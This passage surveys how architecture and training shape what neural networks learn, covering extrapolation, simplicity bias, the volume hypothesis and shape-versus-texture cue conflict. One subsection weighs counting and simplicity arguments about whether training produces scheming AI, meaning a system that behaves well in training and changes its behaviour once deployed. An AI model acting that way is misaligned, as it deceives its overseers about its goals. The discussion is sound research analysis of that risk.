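Architecture can determine whether a network learns a pattern at all. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) describes a task in which two classes form two circles, one inside the other, on a plane in a high-dimensional space. The dimensions outside the plane contain only noise. A wide enough fully connected network with one hidden layer learns to separate the circles however the plane is tilted. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network for images, seldom does when the tilt is random. It still fits the training examples, but by using the noise outside the plane.

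Their explanation starts from how sensitive an untrained network is to each direction of the input. They take the gradient of the output with respect to the input (the tangent kernel uses the gradient with respect to the weights) and average over random starting weights and inputs:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\big]$$

In a fully connected network, $G$ is about the same in all directions, while in a convolutional network it is large in some directions and near zero in others. The claim is that early training changes the network's sensitivity in proportion to $GSG$, where $S$ measures how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Along a direction that $G$ and $S$ only stretch, by factors $g$ and $s$, the change is proportional to $g^2s$. If the data vary equally along two such directions but the network starts with a tenth of the sensitivity to one of them,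 its sensitivity to that one changes at a hundredth of the rate.

Movahedi and colleagues proved this at the start of training for two simple cases, a fully connected network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. They conjecture that it extends to other architectures and that the weak directions stay nearly frozen for the rest of training. The evidence for both conjectures is experimental. In one test, they relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs according to their position along a single chosen direction. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was lower when the chosen direction was weaker in $GSG$. They removed the normalisation layers from these networks because $G$ is hard to compute with them in place, so the result may not carry over exactly to networks used in practice.

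A further experiment tests the idea that networks prefer simple features. The data contained a linear feature and a circular one, either of which was enough to predict the label. When the linear feature lay along a strong direction, the networks used it and ignored the circular one. The weaker the direction, the more they relied on the circular feature, even though it requires a more complicated boundary. Simplicity bias therefore seems to depend on a measure of complexity that accounts for the network's architecture.

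### Beyond the training range

Kernel scores also exist for inputs far from any training example, but there the design of the units largely determines what a network predicts. The most common unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_ix + b_i)$$

Each unit bends the function at one point, where $w_ix + b_i = 0$. Past the last such point, no unit switches on or off, so the function continues as a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sharper result by Xu and others (2021), who used the neural tangent kernel to prove that trained ReLU networks converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. Such networks fail to extrapolate most nonlinear targets, but they can learn linear ones if the training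 examples are diverse enough.

Suppose a ReLU network has learned $\sin x$ very accurately between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $\pi$, the sine is zero and its slope is −1. If the network has matched that slope and its output doesn't bend again past $\pi$, it will continue along the line $\pi - x$. At $3\pi$, the sine is zero again, but the network's output is about −6.3. As with the energy log, more examples from inside the range would not fix this.

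Networks with other units fail in other ways. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. The sigmoid network, whose units have bounded output, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models. A single GELU unit goes flat on one side, but about half of the network's 64 units faced each way, and its output grew roughly linearly in both directions. At $x = 200$, a GELU network gave about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

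These results are for networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and others on eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs, in which networks' predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. On unfamiliar inputs, a classifier with normalisation layers is therefore more likely to give a default prediction than to extrapolate linearly.

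### Choosing between continuations

Testing candidate models more carefully on the data already in hand can fail to rule out bad continuations. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Its main example compares the sine with the first five terms of the sine's Taylor series, a polynomial of degree 9. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two never differ by more than about 0.007, but at $3\pi$ the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796.

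They also prove a limit on any method of choosing. Suppose the data come from one of two functions whose typical (root-mean-square) difference inside the training range is $\varepsilon$, and there are $n$ examples with noise of size $\sigma$. Whatever test someone runs on those examples, for at least one of the two functions its chance of giving the right answer is no more than

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

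where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference of 0.01, noise of 0.1 and 100 examples, the limit is 69%. With 10,000 examples it is above 99.99%, so it no longer rules anything out. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim that data from the training range can never decide. For two given functions that differ somewhere in that range, enough data can tell them apart. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that several of their own experiments, including the noiseless sine, are in the regime where the limit has no force.

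The general claim is still right, for the reason Goodman gave. A smooth function can follow the sine exactly up to $\pi$ and then bend away. In this case $\varepsilon$ is zero and the limit is 50%, however many examples there are.

Standard methods can miss a good choice even when the theorem permits one. In 300 trials on the sine, cross-validation picked the periodic model 81.3% of the time and a polynomial in the other 56 trials. Scoring the candidates on a strip of data just outside the training range picked the periodic model every time. This does not get around the problem, because the strip is new evidence from outside the range, but it suggests that a few extra measurements would be most useful there.

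Without such measurements, the continuation has to come from how the modeller represents the problem. Aguilar and colleagues trained one network on $x$ itself and an identical one on the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Both had errors of 0.3% in the training range. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the first had an error of 155.9%, on a measure where always predicting zero would score 100%, and the second had an error of 0.3%. The pair takes the same value at $x$ and $x + 2\pi$, so the network receives them as one input and never has to extrapolate. In this test the modeller more or less supplied the answer in advance. The other tests are more informative about how far the method goes:

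| Target | Network, plain inputs | Network, matched features | Linear regression, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| $x^2$, trained from 1 to 2 and tested up to 10 | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| Chemical reaction rates (simulated) | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Orbital periods of real exoplanets | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

The figures are errors outside the training range. Matched features were enough for the network to extrapolate well only for the sine, where they map the new inputs onto the old ones. For $x^2$ and the exoplanets, the features are logarithms, which turn the target into a straight line but leave the test inputs outside the training range. Extrapolating in those cases also required a model that would continue the line.

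The features also have to be right in detail, and a network can fit the training data well even when they aren't. In a test with several periodic inputs, the typical error outside the training range was 0.008 with the exact features and 0.554 with no features. It was 0.258 with features whose frequency was 10% too low, although these fitted the training range slightly better than the exact ones.

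Pretraining affects how a model continues a new series. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, had an error of only 8.9% on the sine without any special features. When given values from the polynomial instead, it continued those as a sine wave too, with an error of 99.8%. Its earlier training had apparently biased it toward periodic curves, which happened to suit the sine.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth that stained its slides differently. They measured AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. The network scored 0.998 on the familiar hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the score at the new hospital to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image, which uses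 no physics of dyes, raised it to 0.987. This suggests that a "matched" bias doesn't have to model correctly how the images arose, as long as it stops differences between hospitals from affecting the predictions.

### Exact representation

Rocha and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process behind the data, rather than just a close approximation within the training range. Their best evidence is that ReLU networks extrapolate well on some functions and badly on others. The function $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, and one trained on an interval that includes the corner extrapolates with almost no error. A ReLU network can't represent $x^2$ exactly, and its predictions become inaccurate soon after the training interval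 ends. Too little data or poor optimisation would be expected to cause failures on both functions. The training data must also cover every corner, since a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other forty-seven.

An experiment with the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ illustrates the benefit of an exact rule. The training points were at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and the test points were at distances of up to 4. The function repeats as $x^2+y^2$ grows, so the training data and the period together determine the answer for 56.3% of the test points. A program that searched through formulas recovered the function and was correct on those points almost to the last digit. A group of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on the same points, although the function never goes above 1. These points were on average farther from the training data than the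 other test points, so a warning system based on distance flagged the wrong ones. But the program's list of building blocks included the sine, and when the experimenters removed it, the best formula no longer fitted even the training data well. The program did better than the networks because a person had given it a more suitable hypothesis class.

The paper states that the criterion is not a theorem. Its strength depends on what counts as generalising. If generalising means perfect agreement at any distance from the data, the criterion is close to true by definition. If it means useful accuracy on the new inputs that people meet in practice, the tumour classifier is a counterexample, since it did well at a new hospital without an exact model of tumours. Rocha and colleagues accept that high accuracy on one particular shift doesn't refute the criterion, which suggests that they intend the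 stricter standard.

Training may also fail to find the right function even when the network can represent it. Aguilar and colleagues gave sequence models a task in which the correct label depended only on the position within a repeating cycle. The models made almost no errors on sequences longer than those in training when their position signals were set to the cycle's exact period. When the models had to learn the frequency of those signals, gradient descent did not reliably find the right setting, even though the models could represent it.

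## The preference for simple functions

Deep networks can fit random labels, yet they generalise. The most common explanation is simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions. How much this explains depends on what "simple" means, and researchers use several measures that don't always agree.

### Measures of simplicity

A function that takes seven bits and returns one bit has $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes it completely. One measure of the function's complexity is the length of that string after compression. The ideal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Researchers often use Lempel-Ziv compression instead, which builds a dictionary of patterns as it reads the string, and take the dictionary's size as the score. Other measures are circuit size,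 which is the number of logical operations needed to compute the function, and sensitivity, which is how often the output changes when one input bit flips.

Frequency also works for continuous inputs. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, split a function into waves and average their frequencies $k$, weighted by the size $\tilde f(k)$ of each component:

$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

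Replacing the waves with polynomials of increasing degree gives a measure of polynomial order.

Networks with different parameter norms (the sum of the squared weights) can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next can change the norm without changing any output. The norm of a function therefore has to mean the smallest norm with which a given network can compute it. This measure matters because engineers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes weight decay as acting like a Gaussian prior that favours low-norm solutions.

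The parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, is simple by some of these measures and complex by others.

| Measure | Parity of seven bits |
|---|---|
| Shortest program | Very short: count the ones and check whether the total is odd |
| Circuit size | Six operations if "exactly one of these two" counts as an operation, many more with only "and", "or" and "not" |
| Sensitivity | The highest possible, since every flip changes the output |
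| Polynomial degree | Seven, the highest possible |

Conversely, a function with a longer description can be less sensitive to bit flips. Suppose a function returns 1 on eight inputs picked at random and 0 on the other 120. Specifying the eight inputs takes about 40 bits, and usually no description is much shorter. But flipping an input bit changes the output at most 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the function that copies the first bit.

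Gradient-trained networks do badly on parity. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* cites an earlier study which concluded that they basically cannot learn it from a subset of the inputs. A short program can compute parity, so the simplicity that networks favour can't just be the length of the shortest program.

### Random weights do not give random functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Some functions have far more settings than others. For example, consider a single unit with two input bits that returns 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. Each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. Sixteen of these settings give a constant function. Only two of the 16 possible functions of two bits are constant, so if all functions were equally likely, a random setting would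 give a constant one time in eight. Of the other 14 functions, eleven have one setting each and three, including two-bit parity, have none. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes the same kind of exhaustive count for a unit with seven inputs and about 17 million settings.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a larger network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. It can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. They drew up to ten billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. With equally likely functions, even one repeat would have been astonishing, but some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the $r$-th most common function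 was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

so the top function would have a probability of about 1%. If this pattern holds for functions too rare to sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This fits a bound that Dingle and others had derived for a wide range of input-output maps:

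$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map but not on $f$. The highest probability a function can have therefore halves with every additional $1/a$ bits of complexity.

A probable function has a short description because it comes early in a list of all functions ordered from most to least probable. A function with probability $p$ can't be further down than position $1/p$, since every function above it is at least as probable and the probabilities sum to 1. Its position therefore takes at most about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to write down. That position and a short description of the network are enough to rebuild the list and look the function up.

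A function with a short description can still be improbable, as two-bit parity is for the single unit. The bound also doesn't show that a particular map is biased, since a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it. The evidence that networks are biased comes from sampling.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with circuit size and with two measures related to sensitivity. They also sampled a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and again the more probable labellings were simpler. The measures captured different regularities, and the researchers leave open which best matches regularity in the real world.

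### Weakening the bias

These results show that simplicity bias correlates with good generalisation, but something else about networks could explain their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this by weakening the bias. In a network of tanh units, which have bounded outputs, random functions become more complex as the spread of the random weights, $\sigma_w$, increases. The same change barely affects the prior of a ReLU network.

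They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set, so a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ did much better than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. The $\sigma_w = 1$ networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks learned functions that were too complex. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

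The network with the weaker bias still strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. That was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is

$$P(K) \propto 2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

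When $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to the measured result at $\sigma_w = 1$. When $\alpha = 0.9$, a level 100 bits more complex than another is about a thousand times as likely, so a random draw is nearly always complex.

A larger $\sigma_w$ also changes how training proceeds, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the prior. A better test is whether the prior predicts what trained networks do. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting them all. Mingard and colleagues estimated this probability at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior $P(K)$. The product matched the main features of the distribution of complexities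 that training produced, for both networks and several sizes of training set.

They also ran learners that discarded every function above a chosen complexity. Raising the limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the error of the unbiased learner but hardly affected the network with $\sigma_w = 1$. This supports Wilson's case for soft biases, because a large hypothesis class did little harm when the complex functions in it had little weight.

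In larger networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, increasing $\sigma_w$ again made random functions more complex and lowered test accuracy. Randomly changing a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks.

### Architecture or gradient descent?

Some researchers attribute the success of neural networks mainly to architecture, because networks with random weights already compute simple functions. Others credit gradient descent. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) explains that in linear models, gradient descent provably converges to particular solutions, such as the one with the smallest norm or the one with the widest margin between two classes. Researchers later extended the margin result to some deep networks.

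Teney and colleagues make a strong case that the preference for simple functions comes from architecture. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Nearly all ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Layer normalisation and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) also kept complexity low, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. Width had no effect. Untrained versions of the language model GPT-2 also produced fairly compressible sequences. Not every architecture favours simplicity, however. The researchers built a network with no preference among frequencies, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless on new data.

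These facts are mostly about untrained networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that they apply to trained networks only if gradient descent behaves much like "guess and check", which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data. Chiang and others tried guess and check on small problems and found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the settings that fit, those that generalise well take up much more of weight space than those that don't.

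Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to a poor choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, and learning almost stopped. With a standard starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check stayed the same, because rescaling a layer doesn't change how a ReLU network classifies.

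Chance accuracy on this task is 50%, so a random network that fits the data achieves most of the trained network's improvement over chance. But a network trained by gradient descent makes less than a quarter as many errors as the random one. Architecture could be the main reason networks generalise at all and still leave much of trained networks' low error rate unexplained.

There is a proof that random fitting can work. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, assume that some narrow "teacher" network would label every input correctly. If a random network has probability $\tilde p$ of computing the teacher's function, then guess and check has an error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of examples exceeds

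$$\frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The probability $\tilde p$ can be fairly large because wide networks contain redundant weights. Take a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 1,100 weights, each with 16 possible values, and a teacher with only two hidden units. To copy the teacher, the larger network needs the right values for the 22 weights attached to two of its units, and zeros for the 98 weights that lead out of the others. The remaining 980 weights can be anything. The formula then requires about 3,500 examples to get the error below 10% with 99% confidence, compared with about 31,000 if all 1,100 weights had to be right. Simple functions here are those that need few weights to have particular values, a measure close to circuit size, and the bias towards them helps only if a narrow teacher exists.

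*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check can fail. It studies matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network has to recover a matrix with a simple structure from too few measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check eventually does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. As a linear network gets deeper, with suitable normalisation, guess and check improves until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments. This proof and the earlier one cover different problems, so they don't contradict each other, but together they rule out a general answer to whether guess and check generalises well.

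In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains much of the conflict. Guess and check becomes impractically slow beyond a few dozen examples, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They then used these estimates to find the test accuracy of a typical setting that fits all the training data. The table gives results for their basic network, in percent.

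| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap mostly shrank as data increased, though in a deeper network trained on digits it grew again between 300 and 600 images. Gradient descent did better in every case. The networks had weights of only 1 or −1, and some runs took more than three weeks, so these experiments are very different from modern training.

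Some studies have found that typical weight settings can do better than trained ones. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and others (2026) found this in many models with larger datasets, though the advantage disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled from the large regions of weight space kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, fell to about 75%.

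Training can also erase the effects of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate and 128 images per batch, test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% in every case. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left this gap almost unchanged. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, reduced the gap to 4.3 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, weight decay and altered copies of the images, reduced it to 0.0 points and reached 94.2% accuracy.

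These networks all had the same architecture and differed only in the size of their starting weights. Their normalisation layers largely cancel the effect of weight size on what a network computes, so the 26-point spread may come mostly from large weights slowing down learning, rather than from a different prior over functions. The study shows that a bias measured in random networks can't be assumed to survive every training recipe, but it doesn't show that good training erases the bias of the architecture. Mingard and colleagues also varied the size of the starting weights in their tanh networks, so the size of their effect may also depend on how they trained them.

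### When the target is not simple

A preference for simple functions helps only if the right answer is simple on the same measure. Teney and colleagues tested this with lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depended on the remainder when the sum of the list was divided by 10, 7 or 4, and smaller divisors made it switch more often. Ordinary ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only in the one with the lowest frequency. All three rules are equally short to write down, so frequency predicted the failures and program length did not. (Some networks with other activation functions solved all three.)

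The same preference can lead a network to rely on a shortcut. In another test, each image contained a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. During training, both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predicted the label. The researchers then randomised one of the two to see which the network had used. Networks with a strong bias towards low complexity relied on the colour, which has a simple linear relation to the label. Networks with a moderate bias did best on the digit, and those that favoured still more complex functions did worse.

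Both rules fitted the training data, and the digit was correct only because of the test the experimenters chose. Pakman and colleagues raise a related objection to the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation. Whether a solution "generalises well" depends on the data used for testing, so it can't be a property of the network and its training set alone. A function's simplicity doesn't depend on the test data, so it avoids this objection, but it also can't guarantee that the function will generalise well.

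### Counting arguments about AI goals

Some researchers worry that an AI system could behave well in training only because it has a different goal and expects good behaviour to help it pursue that goal later. Joe Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He examines the argument that training seems more likely to produce a schemer because many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only a few would lead to good performance directly. Carlsmith puts more weight on a loose version of this argument than on a strict count. He estimates that standard training would produce schemers with a probability of about 25%, given goal-directed systems capable of scheming.

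Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that networks always overfit. The seven-bit experiment illustrates their point. Only about one in 220 billion of the functions that fit the 64 training inputs gets at least 58 of the other 64 right, but networks trained on simple targets still learn functions that generalise well. Counting functions is therefore a bad guide to what training produces.

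Evan Hubinger, who has defended a version of the argument, answered that the count should be over programs or settings of the weights. This avoids the problem with overfitting, since most overfitted functions need long descriptions. But it also means that the number of possible goals no longer settles anything. Suppose a schemer with goal $g$ needs $s(g)$ bits of its weights to have particular values, and the rest are free. The share of random settings that give a schemer is then roughly

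$$\sum_g 2^{-s(g)}$$

If there are a million suitable goals and each takes 20 more bits to specify than a well-behaved alternative, a system with one of those goals is about as likely as the well-behaved one. If each takes 40 more bits, the well-behaved system is about a million times as likely. The counting argument therefore needs an estimate of the combined probability of these goals, which a list of them doesn't provide.

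One argument for expecting scheming also appeals to simplicity. A schemer could have a goal with a very short description and work out from it that behaving well in training is useful, whereas a system whose goal is to do what its trainers want might need a long description of their wishes. The argument requires measuring simplicity by something like program length, which ignores how much computation the program does when it runs. If the measure includes computation, the schemer's extra reasoning counts against it. Parity is a reason to be cautious about the argument, because a very short program can compute it but gradient descent is bad at learning the function.

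Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting also has a gap, because an overfitted network fails on new data from the training distribution, while a schemer would pass that test and behave differently only when it detects that it has been deployed. A schemer differs from a system that doesn't scheme in the same way that grue differs from green. To conclude that scheming is unlikely, Belrose and Pope need a measure on which a change of behaviour at deployment is complex. Program length may not be enough, because a system that can already recognise deployment needs only one more condition. Average sensitivity is not enough either, since a function that changes on a few rare inputs scores low. The number of weights that training would have to set might be the right measure, but experiments on small image classifiers and seven-bit functions give no estimate of it for a system with goals.

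Even a good estimate of volume would leave out the effect of the optimiser, which was large in several of the comparisons with random sampling. Belrose and Pope seem right that the number of possible goals is not by itself evidence of scheming. Their further conclusion, that scheming is very unlikely to arise in training, needs evidence about how trained systems behave outside the training distribution.

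## Which cue a model follows, and whether it learns a rule

When several similarities fit the training data equally well, a model's score on more data of the same kind can't show which one it follows. The usual remedy is a conflict test. Experimenters train a model on data in which two cues always agree, test it on items where the cues point to different answers, and count the answers that follow each. The blue sphere was a conflict test for colour and shape. If $n_A$ answers follow one cue and $n_B$ follow the other, the model's preference for the first is

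$$\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}$$

This score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that follows shape on 8% of test images and texture on 2%. It gets the same score as a model that follows shape on 80% and texture on 20%, although the first model can hardly recognise either cue. The score can also rise because a model got worse at using the other cue.

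Restricting the permitted answers can also make a model seem to have recognised a cue that it missed. Suppose the model's best guess for an image is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and then "dog". If the experimenters accept only "cat" and "dog", they will record "cat" as its answer.

A forced choice can also hide that a model uses both cues. If texture contributes slightly more evidence than shape on every image, the model will always choose texture and score zero for shape, even though shape supplied nearly half the evidence. A conflict test also separates only the cues its designers thought of. If all the cubes in the block experiment were wooden and all the spheres were rubber, a learner that went by material would look like one that went by shape.

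### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran the best-known conflict test. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

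The photographs seem to be part of the reason. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, so a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole outlines. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. That network followed shape 81% of the time, so the same architecture can learn to prefer either texture or shape.

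Some later models come closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape score of 87%, the highest for any vision model at the time. But *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that, in models that take both images and text, the size of the language model made no consistent difference to the score. One version of InstructBLIP scored 68.2%, while GPT-4V had one of the lowest scores. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image encoders still mostly followed texture on a conflict test made from TinyImageNet, while encoders trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape.

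Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the texture in the conflict images often comes with colours and bits of outline. It also covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

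Independent evidence for the point about the background comes from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), which reports that removing the background's texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. Kim and colleagues add that many of the images are hard to recognise at all. When convolutional networks could choose from all the labels they had learned, they gave the shape's label for 4% of the images on average and the texture's label for 21%. With a restricted list of answers, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape score calculated from these averages is 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

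Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy people and networks kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A coarse grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a fine one also breaks up the parts of the object. To suppress texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping most edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

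| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, which leaves the texture inside each square intact, so texture alone was not enough for it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance.

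However, smoothing reduced the basic network's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about 2%, and by the researchers' measure it removed only about half of the texture. The network therefore depended on texture more than people did, even if it depended on local shape more than on texture. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial block edges, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

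Both results can be right, because a conflict test measures which cue a model follows when both are present, while suppression measures how much worse it performs when one is missing. A network could need local shape to do well on ordinary photographs and still classify a picture as "elephant" when elephant skin fills most of it. But the claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature does not hold. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images, it relied more on texture for aerial and satellite pictures and more on colour for medical ones.

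### Why an easy cue can beat a reliable one

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network's choice of cue depends both on how well the cue predicts the training labels and on how easily the network can extract it from the input. The paper calls this ease of extraction availability. A shortcut is a cue that is more available but less reliable than the one people want the network to use. Texture can be a shortcut for recognising cats, because it works for most photographs but can fail on a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin is rather like an elephant's.

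In their main experiment, each item had two hidden numbers. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it less often, for example 85% of the time. The researchers spread each number over 100 inputs and multiplied the shortcut's contribution by up to 64, which made it more available without making it more reliable. Because the two numbers were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut a little, so they subtracted that classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's.

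When both cues were equally reliable, networks favoured the more available one, and if that cue was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less reliable. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available cue. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias.

The result for linear models is consistent with the first block model, which was linear and went by shape only because someone had recorded shape on a larger scale. That model had a single training example, which left the choice of cue open, and its training stopped after one step. With thousands of examples in which the cues sometimes disagree, a fully trained linear model can offset a larger input with a smaller weight and reach the same boundary. A nonlinear network can draw many different boundaries through the same data, so the scale still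 affects which one it reaches. Using the neural tangent kernel and some simplifying approximations, Hermann and colleagues proved that the bias is absent in wide two-layer linear networks and present in ReLU ones.

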